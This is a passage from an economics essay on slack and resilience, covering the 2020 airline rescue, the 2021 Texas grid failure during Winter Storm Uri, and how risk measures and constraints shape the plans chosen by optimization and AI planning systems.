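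Unions gave airlines another reason to hold little cash. Matsa's thesis describes how Delta built up its reserves after 2001, which reduced the pressure on its pilots to accept lower pay. By 2004, Delta had fallen far behind its rivals in cutting costs and was in severe financial distress. Its former chief executive complained that financial responsibility had weakened its position in the negotiations. Matsa also found that firms with strong unions and variable profits tend to carry more short-term debt, apparently to keep cash out of the union's reach. Cash is harder to keep as a buffer than a spare engine because unions can bargain for it to be paid out as wages.

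A better test would compare airlines with similar debts, unions and prospects but different chances of a rescue. The 2020 aid covered the whole industry, so it doesn't allow this comparison. Later buybacks are also inconclusive. United announced a $1.5 billion program in October 2024, after the rescue had made future aid seem more likely, but its profits had also recovered by then.

### When a rescue can be worth its cost

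The best defense of the airline aid is that private cash buffers are a wasteful way to protect against a disaster as rare and large as a pandemic. If cash costs an airline 3% a year more than it earns in interest, keeping $12 billion for a crisis that comes once in fifty years would cost $18 billion over that period. A government can borrow when the crisis comes instead of holding cash in advance. The airlines also did not cause the pandemic and could not have prevented it through more careful management.

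Layoffs would also have removed a reserve of trained staff that takes time to rebuild. Pilots need recent practice and up-to-date training, so an airline that dismisses them cannot restart quickly. The payroll aid banned involuntary layoffs while it lasted, but airlines still encouraged thousands of employees to leave or retire early. Some then had to cancel flights in 2021 because they lacked staff.

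A government can protect a service without protecting its owners. In the example with 100 firms, it could keep every firm operating but make the owners bear the full loss of 40. They would again expect to lose 2 without a buffer, so they would pay 1 to keep it. This works less well for a firm with a debt of 90, because its owners have only 10 to lose. Lenders must then bear losses too, so that they have a reason to ask about buffers before lending. Governments can also require a minimum buffer in advance, as they do with banks' liquid assets.

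The airline rescue met these conditions only in part. Airlines had to stop buybacks and dividends until September 2022 and limit executives' pay. But large airlines did not have to repay about 70% of the first round of payroll aid, and the government received rights to buy only a small share of their stock, so shareholders kept most of the value the rescue preserved. The government based the aid on each airline's past payroll rather than its need, so at least a prudent airline did not receive less for having kept more cash.

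Thames Water's owners and lenders face much harsher terms. The largest shareholder has already lost its investment, and the creditors are offering to give up 40% of their main loans. Special administration makes such terms easier to enforce because the government can let the company fail without cutting off anyone's water.

American bankruptcy law also lets airlines keep flying while in bankruptcy. United did so for more than three years, although its old shareholders eventually lost everything. In April 2020, every large airline might have needed bankruptcy loans at the same time, and private lenders might not have provided enough. The government could have made those loans itself and left the shareholders to take their losses.

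## Winter Storm Uri and the Texas electricity market

American airlines could hope for public money in a crisis, but the owners of Texas power plants had a financial reason to prepare for one. A plant that could run during a shortage would be paid more than a hundred times the usual price for its electricity. Nearly half of the state's generating fleet still failed in February 2021. AI had no reported role, so the failure shows how firms behave without AI when the reward for slack is very large but rare.

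### How shortages are meant to pay for readiness

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid for most of the state. Its market is energy-only, so it pays generators for electricity and operating reserves but not for promising to be available next winter. In most hours the price is close to the running cost of the most expensive plant in use. A plant that runs only on the coldest days therefore has to cover its fixed costs during shortages.

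In 2021, the price of electricity in a severe shortage was $9,000 per megawatt-hour (MWh). One MWh is about what an American home uses in a month. The state's utility regulator had chosen this price to represent the value of lost load, the estimated cost to customers of each MWh they want but do not get. Suppose a backup plant has fixed costs of $90,000 a year for each megawatt (MW) of capacity and earns money only when the shortage price applies. It breaks even if that happens for an average of ten hours a year. A hundred hours once a decade would bring in the same total over the decade, if the owner can wait that long.

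Cramton (2022), in *Fostering Resiliency with Good Market Design*, calculated what readiness was worth during the storm. The crisis lasted 103 hours, so a 1,000 MW gas plant that ran throughout would have received, in dollars,

$$9{,}000 \times 1{,}000 \times 103 = 927{,}000{,}000$$

Such a plant costs about $958 million to build. An owner who had sold its output in advance had just as much at stake, because she would have had to pay $9,000 for each MWh she failed to deliver.

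This reward depends on other plants failing. If every owner prepared for the cold, there would be no shortage and the price would stay low, so the last owners to prepare would earn little from doing so.

### How the grid failed

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards, investigated the storm together. Their report, *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), describes a foreseeable failure. ERCOT warned power companies about the cold on 8 February. Over the next few days, wind turbines iced up and stopped, and gas wells froze. On the evening of 14 February, demand reached a winter record of 69,871 MW, and then plants began to fail much faster.

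ERCOT ordered the first blackouts at 1:20 a.m. on 15 February. When demand exceeds supply, the grid's frequency falls below its normal 60 cycles a second. If it stays below 59.4 for nine minutes, generators may disconnect to avoid damage. That morning it stayed there for more than four minutes, and about 17,000 MW of plants were close to disconnecting when operators cut enough demand to bring it back up. Cramton estimates that restarting the grid after a total blackout would have taken many weeks.

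The blackouts lasted almost three days and reached 20,000 MW at their worst. For two of those days, an average of 34,000 MW of generation was unavailable. More than 4.5 million people lost power, and at least 210 died, mostly from causes connected with the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the losses to the Texas economy at $80 billion to $130 billion.

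Gas-fired power plants needed fuel from wells and processing sites, many of which needed electricity from the grid. Most of these sites were not on the lists of customers to protect from blackouts, so some lost power when ERCOT ordered blackouts. Power losses of all kinds caused about a fifth of the fall in gas production. The fuel problems began before the blackouts, however, and 60% of the gas-fired units that had them were already affected when the first blackout started.

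Two neighboring grids had the same weather and also lost many plants, but they cut only 3,418 MW of demand between them at their worst. They imported up to nearly 13,000 MW from farther east, where the weather was milder, while ERCOT can import only slightly more than 1,000 MW. The neighbors' experience suggests that the energy-only market was not the whole problem. Regulated utilities own most of the plants in those grids and can recover approved costs from their customers. Yet 15% of generating units in one of the grids had no winterization plan, compared with 7% in ERCOT and 4% in the part of the other grid that the storm hit.

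### What froze, and the earlier warnings

Across Texas and the neighboring grids, generating units had a combined 4,124 outages, partial losses of output and failed starts. Freezing caused 44.2% of them and fuel problems 31.4%. In ERCOT alone, freezing caused about 48%. In 81% of the freeze-related cases, the temperature was above the minimum at which the owner had said the unit could run.

Many of the parts that failed were small. At one plant, ice in the thin pipes used to measure water flow shut down a 568 MW unit. FERC and NERC estimate that protecting four kinds of component (transmitters, sensing lines, other instruments and wind turbine blades) could have cut the capacity lost to freezing in ERCOT by 67%. That would have been perhaps a third of all the lost capacity, or about 11,000 MW. Cramton puts the average shortage at about 10,000 MW, so even this limited protection might have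 prevented much of the blackout.

Texas had been this cold before. The winter of 1989 is still the coldest on record in Houston and Galveston, with 14 days below freezing in two to three weeks. In February 2011, a milder storm forced ERCOT to cut power for about seven hours. In their report on the outages, FERC and NERC advised power plant owners to maintain their heating cables and insulation, build windbreaks and train staff for winter. Ten years later, more than 40% of the owners they questioned in ERCOT and one neighboring grid said they had not adopted specific recommendations from that report or from a NERC guideline.

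After 2011, plant owners objected to the cost of winterizing and asked who would pay. One industry commenter said "it may be another 30 years before a winter event of this magnitude", but a worse one came in 2021. Texas wind farm owners had also rarely bought the cold-weather package that turbine makers offer.

ERCOT's planners also underestimated the danger. They based their worst case for the winter on the 2011 storm and expected to lose 14,000 MW of coal, gas and nuclear plants, but about 30,000 MW failed. Their method assumed an ordinary number of breakdowns and did not allow for one cold front disabling many plants at once. Their forecast of demand in a severe winter was 14.3% below the actual peak. An optimizer using these assumptions would have kept too little reserve even if its objective had counted every customer's losses.

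### Whether winterization would have paid

Gruber, Gauster and colleagues (2021), in *Winterization of Texan power system infrastructure is profitable but risky*, asked how the present Texas grid would have coped with the weather of the past 71 years. Their calculation, which appeared as a preprint before the journal *Nature Energy* published the study in 2022, has four steps:

1. Estimate hourly electricity demand from temperature.
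2. Assume that gas, coal and wind plants fail at the temperatures at which they failed in 2021.
3. Subtract the remaining capacity from demand to find each year's shortage.
4. Draw 30 years at random from the record, add up their shortages, and repeat this 10,000 times.

The value of avoiding the shortages in one such 30-year period is

$$\text{loss} = 9{,}000 \sum_{i=1}^{30} \frac{d_i}{1.05^{\,i}}$$

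where $d_i$ is the number of MWh missing in year *i*, and the division by 1.05 gives less weight to later years. The model produced nine severe shortages in 71 years, of which 2021 was the largest and 1989 the second largest. Over 30 years, the expected shortage is 2.55 million MWh, and avoiding all of it is worth $11.74 billion.

Winterizing a gas plant and the wells that supply it costs about $450 million per gigawatt (GW, or 1,000 MW). Each additional plant protected brings less benefit, because less shortage remains to prevent. Outcomes vary widely, with 68% falling between about half and double the average.

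| Gas capacity | Average benefit ($ million) | Cost ($ million) | Average gain ($ million) | Gain at the low end of the range ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First GW | 980 | 450 | +530 | +40 |
| 11th GW | 520 | 450 | +70 | −190 |

Winterizing gas capacity paid off on average up to the 13th GW, and winterizing coal and wind plants paid off more easily because those plants do not depend on gas wells. The study therefore does not support the claim that winterization was a waste of money, though it shows that winterizing would have been a considerable risk for many owners.

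Much of this risk comes from the long wait between severe freezes. Texas had no comparable freeze for more than 30 years after 1989. Suppose an owner had winterized a 1 GW gas plant in 1990 for $450 million and collected Cramton's $927 million in 2021. At a discount rate of 5%, that payment was worth about $204 million in 1990, so the owner would have lost money unless smaller shortages had made up the difference. Gruber and colleagues found that severe frosts had not become significantly rarer even though average temperatures had risen, but an owner in 2020 might have concluded that the warmer climate had removed the danger.

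The expected benefit falls only to $9.24 billion without the 2021 weather, so the estimate doesn't depend on knowing about that year's storm in advance. The estimate depends much more on the temperature at which plants fail, which the model takes from a single storm. If every type of plant could withstand another 3°C of cold, the shortages over the 71 years would fall by more than two-thirds. An owner who slightly overestimated her equipment's tolerance for cold could therefore have made an honest calculation and decided against winterizing.

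### Why the right price may still buy too little protection

In a 2022 paper on the Texas blackouts, Mays, Craig and colleagues explain the missing protection by assuming only that investors dislike risk and cannot sell all of it to someone else. Under these assumptions, an energy-only market will have too little protection even if its prices are correct and no one misjudges the weather.

Suppose protecting a power plant against freezing costs its owner 1 unit of money a year and earns her 10 in a year with a freeze. If the chance of a freeze is one in eight each year, protection earns 1.25 a year on average. An owner who cares only about the average will buy it. But an owner who has to repay a bank every year may prefer a certain 0.9 to an uncertain 1.25, in which case she won't pay 1 for the protection.

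A company that sells electricity to households has the opposite problem, because a freeze forces it to buy power at $9,000. It could pay the owner 1.1 every year in return for the 10 she earns in a freeze. The owner would make a guaranteed profit of 0.1, and the retailer would pay 1.1 for protection worth 1.25 on average. With this contract, the owner winterizes, even though the price, the weather and her planning ability have not changed.

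Such contracts are hard to arrange for the life of a power plant. Customers can switch retailers, so it is unwise for a retailer to promise payments for 20 years. A retailer may also expect to go bankrupt in a severe freeze, so it gains little from insuring against one.

In this version of the objective explanation, the owner includes readiness in her objective and values it at the correct price, but she still holds too little because she dislikes risk. The evidence from Texas fits this account but doesn't prove it, because owners who had forgotten how cold Texas can get would have made the same choice. One way to distinguish the two explanations would be to look for owners who tried to sell long-term protection before 2021 and found no buyers.

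The price was probably too low as well. Customers went without an estimated 1 million to 1.6 million MWh of electricity. The Dallas economists' loss estimates therefore work out to roughly $50,000 to $130,000 for each missing MWh, many times the $9,000 that a generator could earn. The plant owner left out most of the damage, like the firm that counts only its own loss from an outage.

The same economists also made a much lower estimate from national output, electricity use and retail prices, valuing a lost MWh at $6,733 for firms and $117.60 for households. The household figure is about 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, close to the ordinary price of electricity, so it can hardly represent what heat was worth to a family in a freezing house. Even with this lower estimate, they calculated that spending up to $430 million a year on prevention would be worthwhile if such a freeze came once a decade.

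### Cramton's defense of the market

Cramton was vice chair of ERCOT's board until he resigned nine days after the blackouts began. He argues that a reward of $927 million for each large plant gave owners every reason to perform, and that no other electricity market had stronger incentives. In his view, a storm much worse than the planners' worst case overwhelmed the system. Frozen gas supplies left many plants without fuel, and heaters in poorly insulated homes pushed up demand. He also credits competition with lower costs and better reliability in normal times.

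Utility Dive, the energy news site that published Cramton's argument, also published a reply by researchers and industry experts, who called his conclusion "alarmingly misleading" and said the market had failed in 2021 just as it had in 2011. ProMarket (2021) blames the design of such markets more generally, arguing that even an ideal one would produce reliability only as a "precarious byproduct" of companies' pursuit of profit.

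Cramton is right that the incentive was strong once the storm was in the forecast, but by then owners could do little more than send out repair crews. Insulating a plant or securing firm gas supplies takes months, and owners have to decide to do it in mild years, when the reward is distant and uncertain. His argument is more useful as a warning against blaming the electricity market for everything. Even an owner who wanted to keep a plant running could have run out of fuel, and only 29% of the generating units that had outages because of fuel had firm contracts for both the gas and its transport.

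He recommends a voluntary market in which generators and buyers trade electricity well in advance, so that they can share the risk of a shortage and plan for it. This market would also help with the problem that Mays and colleagues describe. He would also reward customers for using less power when it is scarce. Carnegie Mellon University's *How Texas electricity regulators can use markets* suggests that ERCOT should require gas plants to have firm fuel contracts if they want to sell power at emergency prices.

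Using high prices to encourage readiness is expensive when it fails. Esposito and Gimon, of the research group Energy Innovation, estimate that the storm added $52.6 billion to the cost of the electricity system. Much of this would have been a transfer from buyers of power to sellers, but customers faced the bill after a blackout that the high prices were supposed to prevent.

### What Texas changed

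Texas mostly responded with rules. A 2021 law requires power companies to prepare their plants for extreme weather and allows inspections. Companies whose plants fail repeatedly must obtain an independent review. Gas facilities that supply power plants have similar duties and can get protection from blackouts only if they are ready to operate in the cold. In October 2021, the utility regulator gave generators until 1 December to take steps such as installing windbreaks and testing freeze protection every month in winter.

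The gas rules may be weaker. The elected Railroad Commission writes them because it regulates oil and gas in Texas, and the industry is a good source of campaign money for its members. The Cato Institute reports claims that the rules contain substantial loopholes, and adds that only another storm like Uri will show whether they work.

The regulator also cut the maximum price from $9,000 to $5,000, starting in January 2022. This protects customers from another huge bill, but Cramton's plant would now earn only $515 million for the same 103 hours. If the benefits that Gruber and colleagues calculated fall in proportion, the first GW of winterized gas capacity would be worth about $540 million and the 11th about $290 million, against a cost of $450 million. Many owners who would have winterized for profit at the old price would now do so only because the law requires it.

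ERCOT has also become more cautious and keeps more plants running to avoid shortages. R Street Institute's *Can resource adequacy be attained without defining what is enough?* points out that fewer shortages mean less income for the plants that depend on them, a problem economists call missing money. It argues that Texas must either restore the conditions an energy-only market needs or consider alternatives. ERCOT's caution can add slack this winter while giving investors less reason to build capacity for later winters.

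### The storm of January 2026

Winter Storm Fern tested the new arrangements in January 2026. Demand peaked at 70,000 to 75,000 MW, as high as the record set just before the 2021 blackouts, but ERCOT avoided rolling outages. Life:Powered's *ERCOT Still Has a Winter Reliability Problem* (2026) reports that power plants have performed much better in recent winter storms than they did in Uri. This is a useful concession because Life:Powered, part of the conservative advocacy group Texas Public Policy Foundation, mainly argues that the grid is becoming less reliable.

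The improvement fits the view that slack returns when firms are required to provide it, since no one had to make the firms worse at planning. But Texas had also added a lot of solar, wind and battery capacity by then, and the worst of Fern lasted only a night, so the storm did not test how the gas system would cope with four days of extreme cold.

Life:Powered bases its argument about the future on the reserve margin, the generating capacity above expected peak demand. It calculates that the winter margin fell from 17.5% before Uri to 10.1% in early 2026, because demand grew faster than the capacity Texas can count on in the cold. The grid therefore got through a storm that winter with a smaller margin than it had on paper in 2021, when much of the spare capacity failed.

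The figure for January 2027 depends on how much batteries can contribute at the peak. ERCOT now expects them to supply 58% of their capacity then, up from 26% a year earlier, which keeps the margin about the same. With the old assumption, the margin would fall to 6.7%. Life:Powered notes that batteries averaged only about 6% of capacity during Fern's coldest night. They can deliver more than that in a single critical hour, but most run down within a few hours, so they would help much less in a freeze as long as Uri.

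The grid looks safer in summer. NERC judged that ERCOT had enough capacity for normal conditions in the summer of 2026 (National Law Review, *The Power Grid Passed Its Report Card. But Read the Fine Print*, 2026). In July, Cobler's *ERCOT* (2026) reported that the grid was meeting record demand but could falter if new data centers help double demand by 2032.

For its own reliability assessment, due in late 2026, ERCOT has to estimate how many of those data centers will be built. The state has paused new connections for them while ERCOT carries out an audit the governor ordered. Officials warned that the pause could affect both the assessment and the demand forecast (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*).

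## Writing resilience into the objectives of planning systems

Someone has to specify in a grid operator's planning software how much to spend on avoiding a shortage, because even a good forecast of winter demand doesn't determine that amount. The owner can do this in four common ways: put a price on unmet demand, forbid certain failures, limit the probability of failure, or give extra weight to the worst outcomes.

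These methods can lead to different plans even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose a power company faces five equally likely winters. Three are mild and cause no outages, one is cold and one is severe. The company has three plans to choose from:

| Plan | Running cost ($ million) | Unmet demand, cold winter (MWh) | Unmet demand, severe winter (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | 90 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
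| Patched | 92 | 0 | 8,000 |
| Full reserve | 100 | 0 | 1,000 |

### A price on unmet demand

When unmet demand has a price, the planner minimizes the average of running costs plus a penalty for each MWh not supplied. Averaged over the five winters, the lean plan leaves 1,800 MWh of demand unmet and the full reserve leaves 200. The reserve costs $10 million more and supplies 1,600 MWh that the lean plan doesn't, so it is worth buying if the price is above $6,250 per MWh. The planner keeps the reserve at the $9,000 that Texas used until 2022 but, with the same forecasts, chooses the lean plan at the present $5,000.

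The owner or a regulator has to set this price, and estimates of what customers lose vary enormously, as the Dallas economists' figures after Winter Storm Uri showed. If the price is too low, the planning system removes the reserve, and if it is too high, customers pay for protection they would rather not buy.

Under a single price, losing 8,000 MWh in one severe winter also counts as no worse than losing 1,000 MWh in each of eight cold winters. The larger loss could leave families without heat for days. A price that rises with the length of the outage would reflect this, but the owner would have to estimate more numbers.

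In research on AI planners, developers often choose the penalties by hand. By default, *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) gives voltage violations and line overloads a weight of 1,000 each. Raising the voltage weight relative to the overload weight reduced voltage violations, and doing the opposite reduced overloads. Such weights determine which limit the planner breaks more often, but they are not estimates of what a failure costs customers.

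### Constraints and the single-failure rule

If the company forbids any plan that leaves more than 2,000 MWh unmet in any of the five winters, only the full reserve qualifies, whatever it costs. This constraint doesn't require probabilities or a value of lost load, so no one can remove the reserve by disputing them. But someone still has to choose the limit. A limit of zero would rule out all three plans and leave the software with no solution, while a limit of 8,000 MWh would allow all three.

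Grid operators already follow a constraint of this kind, the N-1 rule, which requires a grid to keep working after losing any one component, such as a line or a generator. Bienstock and Sisson (2026), in *De-risking solutions to optimization problems*, note that many countries have made the rule law and that the optimization software grid operators use every day includes it.

The rule does not cover cases where many parts fail from a common cause, such as the frozen plants in Texas in 2021. Extending it to more simultaneous failures soon becomes impractical. A grid with 35,393 lines, like one Bienstock and Sisson use for testing, has about 626 million possible pairs of line failures and more than 7 trillion sets of three. They consider a strict rule for three failures too onerous and would rather reduce such risks where that is cheap.

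### A limit on the probability of failure

Suppose the company instead allows at most a 20% chance of an outage in any winter. The lean plan breaks this limit because it has outages in two winters out of five. The patched plan is the cheapest one that meets it. For $2 million, it prevents the small outage, which halves the number of winters with outages, but it leaves the large outage as bad as before.

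A limit on the probability of failure does not account for the size of the failure. The newsvendor's stock had the same weakness against rare floods. *MORSE* (2025), a method for training supply-chain planners, illustrates the problem with value at risk, the loss that a chosen share of outcomes, such as 90%, will not exceed. Adding outliers barely changed this figure but significantly shifted the average loss beyond it.

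The company also has to know the probabilities. If its records contain no severe winter, the patched plan appears risk-free.

### The average of the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst share of outcomes, so it does respond to the size of a disaster. *Adaptive Insurance Reserving with CVaR-Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Macroeconomic Regimes* (2025) gives a formula that suits optimization software:

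$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(L) = \min_{z}\left\{ z + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,E[\max(0,\,L-z)] \right\}$$

Here *L* is the loss, α is the share of better outcomes to ignore, and *z* is a threshold that the software chooses. With α = 0.6, the formula averages the worst 40% of outcomes, which in the example means the two worst winters. At $5,000 for each unmet MWh, the plans cost, in millions of dollars:

| Plan | Each mild winter | Cold winter | Severe winter | Average | CVaR (two worst winters) |
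|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | 90 | 95 | 130 | 99 | 112.5 |
| Patched | 92 | 92 | 132 | 100 | 112 |
| Full reserve | 100 | 100 | 105 | 101 | 102.5 |

For the lean plan, *z* can be 95. Only the severe winter exceeds this, by 35, so the average excess over the five winters is 7. Dividing by 0.4 gives 17.5, and adding 95 gives 112.5.

The lean plan has the lowest average cost, but the full reserve has the lowest CVaR. An owner who cares about both can put a weight *w* on CVaR and 1 − *w* on the average. The weighted cost is then 99 + 13.5*w* for the lean plan and 101 + 1.5*w* for the full reserve, so the planner keeps the reserve if *w* is above one-sixth.

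Experiments suggest that this kind of protection can require little sacrifice of average profit. In work described in the *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025), supply-chain planners trained with a limit on CVaR did much better in the worst cases than planners trained only on average profit, and often earned only slightly less on average.

The owner has to choose the weight and the share of outcomes to average, and the right share depends on how rare the disaster is. If the severe winter comes once in twenty years instead of once in five, and the other years are mild, the worst 40% of outcomes are mostly mild winters. The lean plan then has the lower CVaR, at 95 against 100.6. Averaging only the worst 5% gives the plan with the reserve the lower CVaR again, but twenty years of records would contain only about one severe winter.

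*Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) deals with this shortage of data by extrapolating from less extreme losses. Extrapolation can work if disasters are larger versions of ordinary bad years. In Texas, ordinary breakdowns would probably have been a poor guide to the failures in 2021. The optimizer's curse also applies to estimates of the worst losses.

Limited data can make even a cautious rule unreliable. *Beyond Expected Profit* (2026) points out that a rule for setting stock will give different amounts when it is fitted to different samples of past demand, and that this variation can itself add to the risk of large losses.

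### Penalizing plans that depend on a few links

Bienstock and Sisson penalize a plan for depending heavily on a few places, which they can measure from the plan itself. They observe that cost-minimizing plans are often highly concentrated, even though planners did not ask for concentration.

One of their models ships 94 kinds of goods between 17 locations. The planner could use more than 10,000 combinations of link and departure time, but the original plan used only about 150, and ten of them carried about 45% of the weight. The organization they worked with considered this risky, because an accident in one place could destroy or delay a large share of critical goods. They therefore had the planner minimize

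$$c(x) + \Theta\,\Phi(x)$$

where *c* is the cost of plan *x*, Φ is the largest load on any link at any one time (counting high-priority goods more heavily), and Θ is the weight on that risk. The new plan reduced the risk measure by about a third and cost 8.3% more. It still used about 150 combinations, but the ten largest now carried only about 27% of the weight. The extra cost is approximate, because the solver had accepted an original plan within 5% of the cheapest possible.

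This risk term isn't tied to a particular hazard. A plan that puts less on its busiest link will lose less there to a flood, a strike or an attack, even one nobody predicted. That partly answers the objection that an objective can cover only hazards someone thought of. But spreading goods over many links helps little if they all depend on the same port. In an earlier draft, Bienstock and Sisson quote a similar warning that diversified suppliers may not help much when a disruption comes from somewhere unexpected.

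A smaller example shows how the method finds a safer plan. A company must send 100 units through a network in which any two links might lose half their capacity after the company chooses its routes. Three links leave the starting point. The first can carry 70 units and the second 40.

| Plan | Cost | Units on the three links | Units that arrive in the worst case | Units lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
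| Cheapest | 560 | 60, 40, 0 | 55 | 45 |
| With the risk term | 570 | 70, 20, 10 | 65 | 35 |

In the cheapest plan, the worst failure halves the capacity of the first two links to 35 and 20, so only 55 units get through. The algorithm adds a condition describing this failure and solves again, then repeats this with the worst failure of each new plan. The final plan puts only 20 units on the second link, which can still carry them at half capacity. Under the same failure, 35 + 20 + 10 = 65 units now get through, and no other pair of failures does more damage.

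The worst loss falls by 22% for 1.8% more cost. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely such a loss is, which the risk term leaves out. If two links fail like this on one shipment in 100, the company pays an extra 1,000 over 100 shipments to save 10 units, or 100 per unit saved. Sending a unit costs only 5.6 on average, so this might be worth paying for hospital drugs but not for garden furniture.

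### Why Bienstock and Sisson reject a fixed risk limit

The company could instead set a maximum for the risk measure and look for the cheapest plan below it. Bienstock and Sisson reject this approach, partly because it may be unclear what the limit should be and why. A small change in the limit can sharply change the plan and its cost. If the limit is too strict, there may be no feasible plan, or the solver may run for a very long time or fail. Writing out the full risk measure as a constraint can also make the problem far too large.

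Their method calculates Θ from the improvement the owner wants and the extra cost the owner will accept. With one choice of settings, it either finds a plan that cuts risk by at least 40% for at most 6% more cost, or proves that no plan halves the risk for 1% more. In the small network, it proved that no plan costing up to 1% more could reduce the worst loss by 30%.

A manager can probably answer these questions more easily than she can choose an absolute limit. But a company whose present plan is very dangerous could reduce its risk by 40% and still be in danger. The objection to fixed limits is also weaker where a natural threshold exists, as in the N-1 rule, which has a simple meaning that engineers and regulators can agree on.

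Bienstock and Sisson also tested the method on models of power grids with 13,659 and 30,000 nodes. Overheated lines can fail, so one version of the risk measure was the heat in the hottest line. Under the simplified model of power flow that electricity markets use, the method cut this heat by about half and raised costs by 0.56% and 0.80%. When they applied the same conditions in a more accurate model, the heat fell by 32% and 29%, and costs rose by slightly less than 0.5%.

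This is still a large gain for the price, much as in the forest model. A planner pursuing the last 1% of savings may give up a lot of protection. However, cooler lines are only one part of a reliable grid, and these tests did not simulate blackouts.

### Whether learned limits hold in unfamiliar conditions

AI planners that learn by trial and error in a simulator also need a way to learn limits. A common method is to penalize each kind of violation and adjust the penalties during training until the planner stays within its limits. *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu et al., 2026) compared two planners that scheduled 54 generators on a simulated grid. Both used the same basic learning method, but one only minimized cost, while the other was also penalized for overloaded lines and missing reserves.

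| Planner | Cost per day | Reserve shortfalls | Line overloads | Overloads with 15% more demand | Overloads with line capacity cut by 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost only | £1.58 million | 7% | 36% | 41% | 49% |
| Cost and limits | £3.50 million | 0% | 6% | 9% | 16% |

This comes close to directly testing whether slack returns when the objective changes but the optimizer stays the same. The reserves returned completely, and the second planner had no shortfalls under either stress, even though it had not trained on either. Its schedules cost more than twice as much, but the cheaper ones often overloaded lines, so a real operator could not have used them without changes.

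The stresses were mild compared with a real disaster. An extra 15% of demand is about the size of the error in ERCOT's severe-winter forecast for 2021, but the test did not include the plant failures that also occurred that winter.

Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*, had much less success with the same kind of penalties. Their planners tried to prevent overloads by changing how lines and equipment connect at substations. Even on a grid with only 14 nodes, the planner with limits controlled the grid poorly and broke the overload limit more severely than planners without limits did. Marchesini and colleagues suspect that the limits made the task too hard to learn. A simple rule to do nothing while every line was below 95% of its capacity worked better. With this rule, one planner without limits kept the grid running for 99% of a month, up from 74%.

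The method's success may depend on the task, since choosing between substation layouts is very different from scheduling generators. Supply-chain researchers have had similar trouble. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for the Dynamic Inventory Routing Problem* (2025), several standard learning methods produced no feasible or stable way to restock customers.

A planner that has learned to stay within its limits may still break them in new conditions. *ML-OPF-Bench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested neural networks trained to predict the schedules produced by slower, conventional dispatch software. On a heavily loaded version of the grid with different limits, networks that had been penalized for breaking limits during training broke them about as badly as a network trained without penalties. Many of the failed schedules also looked much cheaper than the best workable one, so a manager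 comparing costs would have seen an improvement.

Only two methods kept violations low, and both corrected the network's schedule against the new limits before using it. In ordinary conditions on the same grid, one of them took about 0.56 seconds per schedule, compared with 0.01 seconds for the network alone. That delay is small enough for most dispatch decisions, but the correction works only if someone has entered the new limits into the software. *Self-Supervised Learning for Soft-Constrained AC-OPF in Multiphase Distribution Systems* (2026) also suggests that hard constraints may help when conditions change, because much of its planner's loss came from voltage violations rather than higher costs.

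A single-author preprint offers weaker support for checking actions just before the planner takes them. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, reports that a filter against unsafe actions kept a small simulated grid running for 158 of 200 steps after a line failure, compared with about 50 without it. On a larger grid that was new to the planners, every version lasted all 200 steps with or without the filter, so that test provides little evidence about whether the filter helps on unfamiliar grids.

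### Owners who count only their own losses

None of these methods gives a company a reason to count its customers' losses. Suppose the power company in the first example loses only $100 in sales for each MWh it fails to deliver. In a severe winter, the lean plan then costs it $90.8 million and the full reserve $100.1 million. An owner who cares only about the worst winter would still choose the lean plan. CVaR puts more weight on the worst outcomes, but it measures them using only the losses that the owner included in the objective.

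The organization in Bienstock and Sisson's logistics study wanted a safer plan because it cared whether the goods arrived. A company that sells power may not have that reason. A grid operator cannot drop the N-1 rule where it is law, but a company that chose its own risk weight could easily set it to zero after a few mild winters, and its customers would not notice until the next severe winter.

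## Rules that force firms to hold slack

A regulator can set a minimum reserve rather than let a company choose its own risk weight. The company may still count only its own losses, but its planner must reject any plan that holds less than the minimum.

### How a minimum changes the plan

Take the drug wholesaler whose own best stock is 100 units, although 133 would be best once hospitals' losses count. If the law requires at least 120 units, the wholesaler will hold exactly 120, because each unit above 100 costs it more than it earns. A minimum of 90 would change nothing. With a minimum of *R*, the firm holds

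$$\max(Q_{\text{own}},\,R)$$

When the wholesaler holds 120 units, the last one goes unsold 84% of the time and prevents a lost sale the other 16%, so holding it costs 0.68 on average. Required units closer to 100 cost less, but the planner would still save money on each one it avoided holding. A stronger planner therefore has an incentive to look for cheaper things that count as stock.

The usual argument for such rules is that a firm's own incentives leave out the harm its distress does to others. The Bank of England's *Containing system wide liquidity risks* made this argument for banks. Diamond and Kashyap (2016), in *Liquidity Requirements, Liquidity Choice and Financial Stability*, add that depositors cannot fully tell whether a bank would survive a run. A bank that holds more cash therefore gets too little recognition for it.

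### Reserve margins on power grids

A grid with 115 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity and an expected peak demand of 100 GW has a reserve margin of 15%. Planners in most of North America choose the margin by simulating many possible years of weather and breakdowns. They add capacity until shortages happen no more than once in ten years on average. Some regulators then make the companies that sell electricity prove they have contracted for their share of the capacity.

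The margin is much less safe if plants can fail together than if they fail only independently. Suppose the grid has 115 plants of 1 GW, each with a 5% chance of being out at the peak. If they fail independently, about six will be out on average, and the chance of losing more than 15 is about 1 in 5,000. Suppose there is also a 2% chance each year that a cold front stops 20 plants together. The remaining 95 GW could not meet the peak even if nothing else broke. This added risk lowers average available capacity by only about 0.4 GW, but it raises the chance of a shortage to about 1 in 50.

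This grid would still pass the one-in-ten standard, because it has only one shortage in fifty years. Like a limit on the probability of failure, the standard doesn't account for the size of each shortage. In 2024, Texas adopted a broader standard that also covers how long a shortage may last and whether operators can rotate the blackouts among customers. But it is a target for the whole system, and no generator has to supply the missing capacity. The state's winterization rules apply to individual plants and address the risk of plants failing together from the same cause, which a reserve margin doesn't account for.

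### The liquidity coverage ratio

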